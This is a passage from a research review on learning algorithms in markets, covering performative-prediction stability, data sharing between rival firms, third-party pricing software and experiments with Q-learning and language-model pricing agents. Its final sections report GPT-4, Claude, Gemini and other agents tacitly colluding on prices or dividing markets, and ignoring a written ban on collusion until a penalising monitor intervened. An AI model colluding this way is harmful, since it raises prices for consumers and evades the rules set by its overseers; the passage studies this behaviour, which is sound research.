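Piliouras and Yu prove that, for any given set of influences, the learners converge to the stable point if their learning rates are small enough and not too unequal, except in some degenerate cases. They then fix the learning rate and increase the total influence, *L = Σ λᵢ*. If there are two features that aren't too strongly correlated and all learners share the same learning rate, the system always becomes chaotic once *L* exceeds some threshold. They call a system chaotic if it has an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come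 arbitrarily close but never stay together.

In one of their simulations, the stable weight on the first feature is 0.70. With *L* = 14 and a learning rate of η = 0.05, their formula moves a learner from a starting weight of 0.20 to 1.00, then 0.84, 0.39, 0.98 and 0.47, with no sign of settling. Near 0.70, each step reverses the sign of a small deviation and makes it 2.15 times as large. At this learning rate, nearby weights stop converging to the stable point once *L* passes about 8.5. Lowering the rate below 0.032 would make them converge again at *L* = 14.

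Competition itself does not cause the chaos. The proof follows learners that start with identical models and update in step, so they behave like one large learner, and the theorem also covers a single learner with enough influence. Piliouras and Yu conclude that chaos becomes inevitable as learners are added, however cautious each one is, but this holds only if each new learner adds influence of its own. In their hedge fund example, λᵢ is a fund's capital, so dividing the same capital among more funds would leave *L* unchanged.

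### Stable mixtures of models

Sometimes no single model is stable. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) recall an example where a learner picks a number between 0 and 1. Every data point is then 1 if the number was at most ½ and 0 if it was higher. If the learner retrains on only the latest data, its number alternates between 0 and 1 forever, with the largest possible error each time. Retraining on all the data so far brings its number toward ½ and reduces its squared error from 1 to about ¼.

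Farina and Perdomo prove that this works very generally if we allow a mixture of models to count as stable. A mixture picks one of the learner's past models at random, and it is stable if no single fixed model would have a lower average error on the data that the mixture produces. Any learner with vanishing regret, as defined in the previous section, generates such a mixture. After *T* rounds, the remaining gain from switching to a fixed model is at most the total regret divided by *T*, on average over the random data. The theorem holds however people respond to the models, and for any number of learners, as long as each has vanishing regret and bounded errors.

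The proof is short because no-regret guarantees hold even when an opponent chooses the data after seeing the model, so they also cover data that responds to the model. The remaining differences between expected and observed errors average out to zero.

This doesn't contradict the chaos result, because Piliouras and Yu's learners keep a constant learning rate, which doesn't guarantee vanishing regret. Farina and Perdomo suggest that their theorem explains why common training methods don't produce runaway feedback. This slightly overstates the result, because the theorem covers the average over a learner's history, and the individual models may keep changing. With several learners, the stable mixture draws all their models from the same past round, so the guarantee doesn't cover companies that each pick an old model independently.

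A stable outcome can also be bad. Suppose the two learners with *b* = 0.8 must keep their parameters between 0 and 100. Retraining brings both parameters to 100 within 26 rounds, and their data then has a mean of 111. Both predictions are 11 too low, but the outcome is stable because no permitted value fits that data better. Farina and Perdomo cite earlier work with worse cases, in which the stable model has the highest error of all the available models on the data it produces.

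### Sellers that ignore their rivals

A learning system that doesn't account for a rival's effect on its data can end up charging prices above the competitive level. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, study sellers that first try random prices independently of each other. Each seller then repeatedly fits a straight line to its own past prices and sales and charges the price that would be most profitable if the line were correct. The line leaves out the rival's price, which the seller may be unable to observe.

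One of their examples uses the same demand as the market above, where a seller loses 0.10 units of sales if it alone raises its price by 0.10. But if both prices have always moved together, the seller's records show a loss of only 0.05 units, because the rival's higher price sent some customers back. The seller then fits the line *q = 1 − 0.5p* and charges 1, the monopoly price. It sells 0.5 units, as the line predicted, so the new data reinforces its mistaken estimate.

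Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Its size depends on *r*, the covariance of the two prices divided by the variance of the seller's own price. The estimated slope is −1 + 0.5*r*. If both sellers have the same *r* and the same average price, their prices settle at 1/(1.5 − 0.5*r*), which is 0.667 when *r* is 0, 0.80 when it is 0.5 and 1 when it is 1.

The sellers start with independent random prices, so the correlation develops later. Suppose both begin with prices around 0.50. The best response to 0.50 is 0.625, so both raise their prices at about the same time, and their records contain low prices for both followed by high prices for both. This makes customers look less sensitive to price, and the sellers raise their prices further. Baek and colleagues prove that this joint movement sustains itself, because no seller can be the first to drop back below its own past average.

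When all sellers start from the same average price, experiment very little and run the program for a long time, the outcome depends on that starting price. If it is between the Nash and monopoly prices, prices stay there. If it is below the Nash price, they rise to the monopoly price. In 2,500 simulations that started at 0.66, just below the Nash price, about a quarter ended near the Nash price and most of the rest ended near the monopoly price.

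Sellers with different starting prices also end up above the Nash price if their averages are on the same side of it and similar enough. If the averages cluster at random, the chance of this is at least a quarter for any number of sellers. The effect also appeared in a simulation of 801 Boston rentals with more realistic demand, often within five rounds of repricing. But that simulation is built on the assumption that the observed rents were competitive, so it can't show whether actual rents in Boston were too high.

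Continued experimentation removes the bias. In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, Wu and Zeevi (2026) call sellers oblivious if they ignore rivals' prices when estimating demand. If oblivious sellers keep making independent random price changes without shrinking them over time, the correlation fades and prices converge to the Nash level. If the changes shrink, prices can settle almost anywhere from near-competitive to near-monopoly levels, depending on chance. In simulations with two sellers, most runs ended above the Nash price when both experimented equally, but prices clustered around it when one experimented much more than the other. Wu and Zeevi therefore consider the high prices brittle.

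They also argue that sellers will be drawn into experimenting more. A seller that varies its prices much more than its rivals learns its demand correctly, while the others generally keep making costly errors, so each seller tries not to experiment less than its rivals. Experimenting also costs money: in the running example, a seller that randomly moves its price up or down by 0.10 loses 0.01 a round, about 2% of its profit.

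This argument's weak point is that it measures errors by regret, here against the best response in each round, and low regret doesn't necessarily mean high profit. When both sellers charge 1, each earns 0.50 but could earn 0.5625 by charging 0.75 while the other kept charging 1. Each therefore has a regret of 0.0625 a round but still earns more than the competitive profit of 0.444. An owner who watches profits would see little reason to start experimenting. Wu and Zeevi also find that informed sellers always do better than oblivious ones, but this comparison assumes that the oblivious sellers never stop experimenting.

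Both papers trace high prices to the same correlation, so in practice the outcome depends on how much sellers vary their prices independently. The results also matter for how regulators inspect pricing software, because a program that takes no competitor data as input can still be linked to a competitor's program through its own sales figures.

### When better training makes results worse

Trivedi and colleagues argue that a system can do worse after deployment precisely because it fits past data better. Let *J_train* be its performance against other people's and programs' past behaviour, and *J_deploy* its performance once they have adapted to it. A system has the **self-undermining property** if the small change that improves *J_train* fastest makes *J_deploy* worse:

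*∇J_train · ∇J_deploy < 0*.

They derive the property from four conditions:

- Everyone else plays a best response to the deployed system.
- These responses change smoothly as the system changes.
- If the others stood still, a better fit to past data would also improve results in deployment.
- The others' adaptation harms the system's owner.

If the others also react strongly enough, the harm from their reactions outweighs the direct gain. The derivation does little more than add these two effects, so the main question is how often reactions are both harmful and that strong. As written, the last condition is also too weak. It requires only that higher values of the others' policies hurt the owner, but the proof also requires those values to rise.

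The two-learner example meets the requirements only when the coupling is strong. Suppose one learner retrains and the other then fully adapts. Each increase of 1 in the first learner's parameter moves its own data by *a* + *b*²/(1 − *a*). With *b* = 0.5 this is 0.66, so retraining brings the learner closer to its data even after the other learner has responded. With *b* = 0.8 it is 1.21, so each retraining leaves the learner further behind. This shift passes 1 at the same value of *b* as the loop gain does.

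In the pricing example, the property holds only in a narrow range of prices, between 0.667 and 0.714. In that range, a price cut would raise the seller's profit if the rival kept its price fixed, but lowers profit once the rival cuts its price too. As in the previous section, a seller whose rival's program always plays a best response earns the most at 0.714. Above that price, a cut raises profit even after the rival follows. Below 0.667, the seller gains by raising its price, and the rival's response adds to the gain. A seller that cut its price from 0.714 to 0.667 would lose less than half a percent of its profit.

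Assuming best responses is also demanding. Trivedi and colleagues themselves point out that people and institutions often take months or years to adapt. A developer may have replaced the system by then. As evidence from practice, they cite studies in which regular users of satellite navigation formed weaker mental maps and people with spell-checkers paid less attention to spelling. In both cases users adapted to the technology without making it perform worse. A spell-checker doesn't get worse at catching errors when its users stop looking for them, but those users do need it more.

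## When rivals gain by sharing data or a supplier

The learning systems in the previous section changed one another's data without their owners intending it. Rivals can also link their systems on purpose, by exchanging data or buying pricing software from the same supplier. Either step can raise a firm's profit but also strengthen its rival.

### Sharing news about demand and costs

Economists studied a simpler version of this problem in the 1980s. In their models, each firm expects to learn something that its rivals don't know and decides beforehand whether to share it. *Duopoly information equilibrium* (Vives, 1984) compares firms that set prices (Bertrand competition) with firms that set quantities and let the market determine the price (Cournot competition). Suppose two firms sell substitutes and neither is sure how strong demand will be. A price-setting firm then does better by sharing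 what it learns, whatever the other firm does, while a quantity-setting firm does better by keeping it secret. For complements, such as printers and ink, the results are reversed.

The answers also reverse when the unknown is a firm's own cost. Li (1985), in *Cournot oligopoly with information sharing*, proved that quantity-setting firms reveal everything about factors specific to themselves and nothing about a factor they have in common.

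The market from the earlier sections, where a firm sells *1 − pᵢ + 0.5pⱼ* units, illustrates all four cases. For unknown demand, suppose the 1 is replaced by 0.8 or 1.2 with equal probability, and only one firm knows which. For unknown cost, suppose the informed firm's cost per unit is equally likely to be 0 or 0.40. The table shows the informed firm's average profit.

| Unknown | Firms set | Profit if secret | Profit if shared |
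|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Prices | 0.454 | 0.462 |
| Demand | Quantities | 0.510 | 0.499 |
| Informed firm's cost | Prices | 0.339 | 0.337 |
| Informed firm's cost | Quantities | 0.368 | 0.369 |

When a firm shares news of strong demand, a rival that sets prices raises its own, which sends customers to the firm when they are most valuable. A rival that sets quantities produces more, which pushes down the firm's price. News that the firm's costs are low has the opposite effect. A price-setting rival expects the firm to charge little and cuts its own price, while a quantity-setting rival expects it to produce a lot and so produces less. *A general model of information sharing in oligopoly* (Raith, 1993) brought nearly all such results into a single model and found that a few simple principles explain them.

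These results assume that firms commit to a policy before they learn the news. Darrough (1993), in *Disclosure Policy and Competition*, points out that their incentives change once they learn it. In the quantity-setting example, a firm that learns demand is weak earns 0.307 if its rival knows and 0.270 if it doesn't, so it would rather tell its rival. Rivals will then take silence as a sign of strong demand. Darrough concludes that quantity-setting firms would disclose almost all their news about demand, although they would have preferred to commit to secrecy.

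Clarke (1983) found that quantity-setting firms never all have an incentive to share what they know about the market unless they can also coordinate their output. An exchange of demand forecasts between such firms therefore suggests collusion. The same exchange between price-setting firms is much weaker evidence of it, because each would gain from sharing even if they kept competing.

### Sharing training data to lower costs

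A shared demand forecast helps a rival choose its price or output. Shared training data can also improve the rival's product or make it cheaper to supply. *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2023) gives the example of taxi firms that use records of past trips to schedule their drivers. If two firms pool their records, both can schedule better, but each faces a more efficient rival.

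In their model, a firm with *n* records has an expected cost per unit of

*c(n) = a + b/n^β*.

Here *a* is the cost with a perfect model and *b/n^β* is the extra cost of an imperfect one. The exponent β lies between 0 and 1 and is lower for harder tasks. When β is 1, twice as much data halves the extra cost, and when β is 0.5, halving it takes four times as much data. γ measures how similar the firms' products are, from 0 for unrelated products to almost 1 for nearly identical ones. The firms pool their data only if both expect to profit.

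If the firms set quantities, the condition for one of them to gain simplifies to

*2 × (fall in its own cost) > γ × (fall in its rival's cost)*.

The firm with more data saves less from pooling, so it is likely to be the one that refuses. Suppose the firms have 100 and 25 records and β is 1. Pooling cuts the large firm's extra cost from *b*/100 to *b*/125 and the small firm's from *b*/25 to *b*/125. The small firm saves 16 times as much, so the large firm gains only if γ is below 0.125, meaning the products barely compete.

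The next table applies Tsoy and Konstantinov's conditions to other cases. It gives the smallest share of the combined data that a rival must contribute for a firm to gain from pooling.

| Products | Firms set | Easier task (β = 1) | Harder task (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly different (γ = 0.5) | Quantities | 33% | 31% |
| Fairly different (γ = 0.5) | Prices | 35% | 32% |
| Very similar (γ = 0.9) | Quantities | 40% | 39% |
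| Very similar (γ = 0.9) | Prices | 47% | 46% |

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that weaker competition and harder tasks both favour sharing. Competition is weaker when products differ more and when firms set quantities instead of prices. Harder tasks favour sharing because extra data remains valuable even to a firm that already has plenty. In these cases, though, task difficulty matters much less than product similarity. Halving β, which makes the task harder, lowers the threshold by 1 to 3 percentage points, while making the products less similar lowers it by 7 to 14.

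Firms that can't agree to pool all their data may still share some of it. Tsoy and Konstantinov assume that they reach the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two firms' gains. The smaller firm then hands over all its data. If the firms hold 100 and 25 records, compete by setting quantities and face an easy task, and data affects only a small part of their costs, the larger firm gives about 3 records in return when γ is 0.5 and fewer than 2 when γ is 0.9.

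With more firms, the largest are again the most reluctant to share data. In one version of the model, each firm either joins a common pool or stays out, and the firms that stay out are always those with the most data.

When two quantity-setting firms pool their data, the combined gains of firms and consumers also increase if the firms' costs were already similar. But in a variant of the model where consumers spend a fixed share of their income on two identical products, the firm with more data never gains from pooling.

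### Competing on the quality of a model

Many search engines and recommendation sites compete on how well they predict what customers want, and hardly at all on price. Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, model such a market in two steps. A new customer chooses a firm, then accepts or rejects its offer. The probability that she accepts is the firm's precision, *P(N)*, which rises with the amount of data *N* that the firm has after any sharing. Firm *i*'s market share is

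*mᵢ = P(Nᵢ)^r / [Σ P(Nⱼ)^r + P₀]*,

where *r* is how sensitive customers are to precision and *P₀* is the appeal of firms outside the arrangement. The firm's profit is *mᵢ × P(Nᵢ)*, the probability that a new customer buys from it.

For example, let *P(n) = 1 − 1/√n*, with *r* = 1 and no outside firms. A firm with 100 records has a precision of 0.9 and a rival with 25 has 0.8, so the larger firm attracts 0.9/1.7, or 53%, of customers.

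| Arrangement | Large firm's records | Small firm's records | Large firm's profit | Small firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 100 | 25 | 0.476 | 0.376 |
| Small firm shares, large doesn't | 125 | 25 | 0.485 | 0.374 |
| Equal-gain contract | 125 | 27.5 | 0.482 | 0.381 |
| Full sharing | 125 | 125 | 0.455 | 0.455 |

Full sharing gives both firms a precision of 0.911 and produces the most sales overall. The large firm would still refuse, because its market share would fall to half and its slightly better model wouldn't make up for the loss.

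The equal-gain contract avoids this by raising both firms' precision by the same percentage, which leaves their market shares unchanged. The large firm receives all 25 of the small firm's records, and its precision rises by 1.2%, from 0.9 to 0.911. The small firm's precision must therefore rise from 0.8 to 0.809. That takes 27.5 records, so it receives about 2.5. Both profits rise by about 1.2%. In general, firm *i* ends up with

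*Nᵢ = P⁻¹[P(n_total) × P(nᵢ)/P(n_largest)]*

records, where *P⁻¹* gives the number of records needed for a certain precision.

Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that an arrangement is Pareto-optimal (no firm could do better without another doing worse) exactly when at least one firm receives all the data. This doesn't narrow the choice much, since all three sharing arrangements in the table qualify, including the one in which the small firm gives away its data and loses profit. Both firms gain if the large firm hands over between about 0.8 and 9.4 records, and they would have to bargain over the exact number.

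The contract also raises combined profit by only 0.010, compared with 0.058 for full sharing. If the small firm could pay the large one 0.05 for full access, they would earn 0.405 and 0.505, both more than under the contract.

To estimate the gains in practice, Colin-Mourre and colleagues trained models on hotel bookings from the travel site Expedia. They measured how accuracy rose with the amount of data, then divided 20,000 records among two to ten imaginary firms. The equal-gain contract raised profits by 8% to 68%. Gains were largest when predictions were hard and the firms had similar amounts of data. But only the accuracy curve comes from real data. The formula above determined how customers chose between firms, and nobody has tested whether real travellers respond to small differences in accuracy this way.

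### Misreporting and free-riding

A firm might try to gain more from such a contract by hiding some of its data. Suppose each firm sends a copy of its records to a trusted intermediary, which determines what each firm should receive. A firm that sends only some of its records can still use the rest itself, while its rivals have less data to use.

Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that a firm can't gain by hiding data under the equal-gain contract if each additional record improves precision by less than the one before. In the example, if the large firm declares only 50 of its 100 records, it still receives all 25 of its rival's. But the firms now look more alike, so the contract gives the small firm 7.3 records instead of 2.5, and the large firm's profit drops from 0.482 to 0.478. If the small firm declares only 10 of its records, it receives almost nothing and ends up slightly worse off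 than without sharing.

The Expedia accuracy curves didn't fully meet the condition for this proof, but firms still gained little by hiding data. One dishonest firm could increase its profit by at most 0.04%, and when two firms hid data, neither gained more than 1.4%.

The proof doesn't cover firms that exaggerate how much data they have. A firm that has to hand over its records can't claim more than it hands over, but it could include invented ones. Somebody would have to check the records' quality, because the model treats them all as equally informative.

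Free-riding is a separate problem, in which a firm collects less data because it can use what others collect. Both models take the size of each dataset as given, so they can't predict how much less firms would collect. Full pooling does nothing to discourage free-riding, since every firm gets the same data regardless of how much it contributes. Under the equal-gain contract, a firm with less data of its own gets a less precise model, which preserves some of the incentive to collect.

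### Privacy, differing data and entry

Both models leave out privacy law. Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest that firms could share only the records of customers who consent. If few of a rival's customers agree, the rival may contribute less than the share that makes pooling worthwhile, and a firm could then decide not to pool at all.

The models also assume that all the data comes from the same source, although two taxi firms may serve different districts. Tsoy and Konstantinov examine a simple case in which each firm needs to estimate its own average trip time. The more these averages differ, the less each firm learns from the other's trips. But the benefit shrinks in the same proportion for both firms, so the condition for sharing doesn't change. They note that in other cases, data from a different source can make a model worse.

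Neither model includes new firms entering the market. The equal-gain contract would do little for an entrant because it keeps relative market shares unchanged. Sharing can also hurt firms outside the arrangement. In the example above, if a third firm with 25 records didn't share while the other two pooled all their data, its profit would fall by almost 5%. Such effects are one reason some lawmakers order large firms to give rivals access to data.

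### A supplier that sells pricing software

Rivals that never exchange data can still depend on each other through a common supplier. Harrington (2022), in *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition*, asks how a developer that makes its money by selling pricing software would design it. In the model, the software can track changes in demand that the firms can't see. The developer chooses a pricing rule and a fixed fee, and each of two firms decides whether to buy.

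The most a firm will pay is the difference between its profit with the software and its profit without it. If the developer expects both firms to buy, it maximises

*(profit from adopting when the rival adopts) − (profit from not adopting when the rival adopts)*.

A cartel would maximise only the first of these terms. The earlier market shows how much this matters when the 1 in its demand formula is replaced by a value equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2. Consumer surplus is what buyers' purchases are worth to them minus what they pay.

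| Pricing | Price when demand is weak | Price when demand is strong | Profit per firm before fees | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.969 |
| Each firm designs its own | 0.533 | 0.800 | 0.462 | 0.924 |
| Developer's software | 0.467 | 0.867 | 0.464 | 0.909 |
| Cartel | 0.800 | 1.200 | 0.520 | 0.520 |

The developer couldn't sell software that set cartel prices. If both firms used it, each would earn 0.520, but either could earn 0.5625 by refusing it and charging a steady 0.75. The developer therefore keeps the average price at the competitive level of 0.667, so that refusing isn't attractive, but makes prices respond to demand as strongly as a cartel's would. A firm without the software can't exploit these swings because it doesn't know when they will come.

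Buyers lose even though the average price hasn't changed, because they buy more when demand is strong and the price is high. The average price per unit sold therefore rises from 0.667 without software to 0.693 if each firm designs its own and 0.697 with the developer's. In Harrington's own example, the range of prices is 76% wider with the developer's software than with software that firms design themselves. The harm is greater when products are more similar, because competition would otherwise have made prices less sensitive to demand.

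The firms gain nothing in this example either, because a fee of 0.020 takes the entire benefit and leaves each with the 0.444 it would have earned if the software didn't exist. They still buy it because neither can do better by refusing.

Average prices can rise if demand hardly varies. In that case, the developer sells to only one firm and designs the software to commit that firm to a higher price. Its rival follows, as in the earlier example of a slow and a fast firm.

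Real firms can often override a recommended price. Harrington and Ortner (2025), in *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm*, allow for this in a model with many firms. A firm is tempted to charge less than the recommended price when demand is strong and more when it is weak. The developer prevents this by threatening to stop serving firms that don't comply. The average price again stays at the competitive level. Prices respond more strongly to demand when firms value future profits more and when more of them adopt the software.

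### Independent and coordinated adoption

The result changes if firms agree to adopt the software together, as plaintiffs allege in the RealPage litigation. If one firm in the agreement refuses, none of them adopt, so the firm that refuses no longer has to compete against rivals that use the software. *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement* (Harrington, 2024) shows that the developer then designs the software as a cartel manager would. In the running example with many firms, if half of them agree to adopt, they charge 0.780 on average and the others charge 0.683. If all of them agree to adopt, the average price is 1. If firms decide independently, the average price stays at 0.667 no matter how many adopt.

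Harrington proposes using this difference as evidence in court. If adopters' average price rises as more firms adopt, that suggests an agreement. Investigators would need to rule out other explanations, such as low-cost firms adopting first. If high-cost firms adopt first, the effect of an agreement may not show up in the average price.

In the same model, the software is worth more to each firm when more of its rivals use it, so growing adoption is not suspicious in itself. With the figures above, the software's value to a firm doubles from 0.010 when almost no rivals use it to 0.020 when all of them do.

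The finding that independent adoption leaves average prices unchanged assumes that there is only one developer, that firms know how its software sets prices, and that its fee doesn't depend on their profits. Harrington points out that a developer paid a share of profits would have a reason to set monopoly prices. In *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law*, he also accepts that a developer may have an incentive to recommend prices above the competitive level without the firms' knowledge. A defendant in litigation over such software hired Harrington after he had begun the 2024 study, but no outside party funded that study or his paper with Ortner.

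These models also assume that the developer can track demand without using its clients' private records. If it learns about demand from those records, it passes information between rivals. Vives's result implies that price-setting firms can gain from this sharing even without an agreement.

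## Experiments with pricing algorithms and language model agents

Experimenters can run pricing programs to find out how they learn or which rules they follow, whereas theorists have to assume this. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) introduced the simulated market that many later studies have reused.

### Two sellers that learn by trial

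In this market, two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make, and each chooses one of 15 prices every period. If each chose the best response to the other's price in a single period, each would charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223. A single owner of both products would charge about 1.93 and earn 0.337 on each.

Each seller uses Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table of estimates, *Q(s, a)*, one for every price *a* in every situation *s*. A situation is the pair of prices from the previous period, so there are 15 × 15 situations and 3,375 estimates. Each estimate is the total profit the program expects if it charges that price now and chooses well afterwards, with later profits discounted. After earning a profit π and reaching a new situation *s′*, the program updates a single estimate:

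*new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]*.

The learning rate α is the weight on the latest experience, and the discount factor δ is 0.95. Suppose α is 0.15, the old estimate is 6.00, the seller earns 0.34, and the best estimate in the new situation is 6.20. The new estimate is then 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.34 + 0.95 × 6.20), or 6.03.

In period *t*, the program picks a price at random with probability *e^(−βt)* and otherwise charges the price with the highest estimate. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, β is 0.000004, so a program still chooses at random about two thirds of the time after 100,000 periods and about 2% of the time after a million. The programs start with no knowledge of the market and can't communicate except through their prices.

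Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain,

*Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)*,

which is 0 if sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 if they earn as much as a monopolist. Across a wide range of values for α and β, the average profit gain was between 70% and 90%. In the setting above it was 85%, or a profit of about 0.32 per seller.

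High profits alone don't show that the programs punish price cuts, because they may not have learned that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one trained program to cut its price for a single period, then let both programs follow the strategies they had learned. The rival cut its price in response, and after a short price war both prices gradually returned to their earlier level.

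Even a short punishment can be enough to deter a price cut. If both sellers charge the monopoly price and one lowers its price to 1.66, it earns 0.412 that period, a gain of 0.075. A single period at competitive prices afterwards costs it 0.115, which is more than the gain even after discounting.

The programs also competed much harder when punishment couldn't work. With a discount factor of 0.35, which makes future losses matter little, the profit gain fell to 16%. Programs with no memory of past prices earned only slightly more than the coarse grid of prices would explain.

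### Doubts about the Q-learning results

The training takes far too long for most real markets. In the middle of the range that Calvano and colleagues tested, the programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle, which is 97 years if prices change hourly. Prices began to rise much earlier, but a firm would still lose money for years by charging random prices. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argued in 2022 that a rival could also exploit such a program while it was training, so a sensible firm might not choose it.

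Both sellers also used the same algorithm with the same settings. Calvano and colleagues found that collusion persisted when the sellers' costs and demand differed, but real competitors may buy software that learns in completely different ways.

A third doubt is whether learned punishment causes the high prices. In 2008, Waltman and Kaymak found that Q-learning sellers restricted their output even when they had no memory and so could not punish rivals. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes later found that prices usually became competitive if the programs updated their estimates for every possible price each period, not just the one they had charged. That requires enough economic knowledge to calculate what the other prices would have earned.

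Calvano and colleagues have a good answer for their own programs. In the setting above, both sellers played best responses to each other in about half of the sessions, and on average a seller lost only about 0.2% by not doing so. This shows that the trained programs gave up little profit, but the training is still long, and the result doesn't explain why a firm would pay for it.

### Faster learning

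Q-learning is slow partly because it treats every price as unrelated to every other, so if it finds that 1.80 is profitable, it learns nothing about 1.84. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) tested a newer method, soft actor-critic, in the same market. This method uses one neural network to estimate how profitable each price is and another to choose prices. Updating the estimate for one price also changes the estimates for nearby prices, and the program learns to experiment more where it is less certain.

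Frick ran 100 simulations of 50,000 periods each, or about six years of hourly price changes per simulation. Profit gains ranged from 10% to 60% and averaged about 30%. This is much less than the Q-learning programs achieved, and even less than the 40% that two sellers would get by charging random prices from the permitted range.

To test for punishment, Frick froze the trained programs and forced one seller to play its best response to the rival's last price for one period. In 36% of these tests, the seller gained nothing over the following 100 periods. In those cases, the rival typically punished the price cut for one period, and then the sellers gradually raised prices back to the old level, matching each other's increases. When the seller repeated these cuts for five periods, 83% remained unprofitable.

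The abstract gives the 36% as a share of simulations, but Frick tested each of the two sellers separately. Both sellers in a market must pass for their prices to be best responses to each other, so the share of such markets is at most 36%. Passing also doesn't prove collusion, since a seller that already charges the competitive price would gain nothing by switching to its best response. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive, 41% of the tests found no gain.

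The simulations show that programs can learn to punish price cuts within years rather than a century, but not that they do so reliably. Learning to do this is harder with more sellers. With three sellers, the average profit gain fell to about 25%, and with four, punishments took around 100,000 periods to become effective.

Frick also reports that another common method, proximal policy optimisation, reached profit gains above 80% in about 5,000 periods, or about seven months if prices change hourly. Sellers using this method did not learn to punish a rival's price cuts and charged high prices whatever the rival did. Customers would pay more in that market than in Frick's main simulations, at least until one seller learned that it could undercut the other without being punished.

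### Language models that set prices

A language model can start setting prices without any training in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two agents based on GPT-4 into a version of the same market for 300 periods. Each period, an agent received up to 100 periods of price history, its own sales and profits, and its notes from the previous period. It then wrote new notes and set a price. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit, but did not mention collusion or reveal that its rival was also a program.

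Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the agents' instructions, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that the agent shouldn't do anything to undermine profitability. The other encouraged experiments and mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. The extra information in the second version doesn't explain the difference, because agents given the first version also said, when asked, that undercutting increases sales.

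The agents may have set high prices partly to avoid price wars. Of 88,419 sentences in their plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and nearly all of those were about avoiding one. To check whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to an earlier period, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the agent set its price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. The written plans therefore affected prices, though avoiding price wars explains only part of why prices were high.

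The evidence that the agents punished price cuts is weaker. Under the first version of the instructions, when one agent cut its price by 10 cents, the other cut its own by about 1 cent in the next period, and part of that cut persisted. Fish and colleagues read this as consistent with reward and punishment. But prices are strategic complements in this market, so a seller with no thought of retaliation would also lower its price when its rival did. Near the competitive price, its best response to a lasting 10-cent cut would be to cut its own price by about 4 cents.

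The high prices persisted in tests with random changes in demand, products of unequal quality and different language models, and again when Fish and colleagues used GPT-5.2 in February 2026. A shop owner might not expect this. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, its answer was no.

### Dividing up products

Sellers can also avoid competing by specialising in different products. Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, had pairs of GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 agents, acting as firms, decide how much to make of each of two products. Each firm could make one product more cheaply than its rival. Without communicating, the firms divided the market, each withdrawing from the product that the other made more cheaply.

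Some specialisation would happen under ordinary competition too. Suppose each product sells for 1 minus the total quantity, and costs one firm nothing to make and the other 0.20 per unit. Competing firms would make 0.40 and 0.20 units, and the price would be 0.40. If the high-cost firm stayed out, its rival would make 0.50 units and charge 0.50. With two such products and the cost advantage reversed for the second, each firm would earn 0.25 if it made only its low-cost product, instead of 0.20 if they competed in both. Either firm could then earn another 0.0225 by selling a little of the product it had left to its rival, so a firm that stays out completely gives up profit.

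In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including pairs from different providers, and tested two ways to prevent collusion. A written prohibition in the agents' instructions brought no reliable improvement. When a separate program monitored the market and imposed penalties under published rules, the share of runs with severe collusion fell from 50% to 5.6%.

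In the pricing experiment, by contrast, a few innocent-looking words changed prices substantially. A firm evidently can't assume that a language model will respond more strongly to an explicit ban than to an incidental phrase. Penalties worked better in this market, but the program imposing them had access to every firm's output, which few regulators have.

### Markets with different models

Competing firms may well use models from different providers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* tested such markets with the cheapest available Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek models. Each market had four sellers, a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. The sellers either all used the same model, split evenly between two models, or each used a different one, which gave 11 combinations. Each combination ran 20 times for 200 periods, and the results below come from the last 50 periods of each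 run.

| Sellers | Average profit gain | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
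| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

Profit gain can be low even when prices are high. In most of the all-GPT markets, prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying. Those sellers earned less than they would have by competing, and the customers who still bought paid more than a cartel would have charged.

Gemini sellers tended to lead prices upward. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices then fell quickly for about 30 periods before they mostly stopped changing. Markets that started at higher prices often settled at higher prices. Profits in a market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers were close to those in an all-Gemini market. But the differences between mixed and single-model markets are uncertain, because none is statistically significant after the study's main correction for testing seven combinations.

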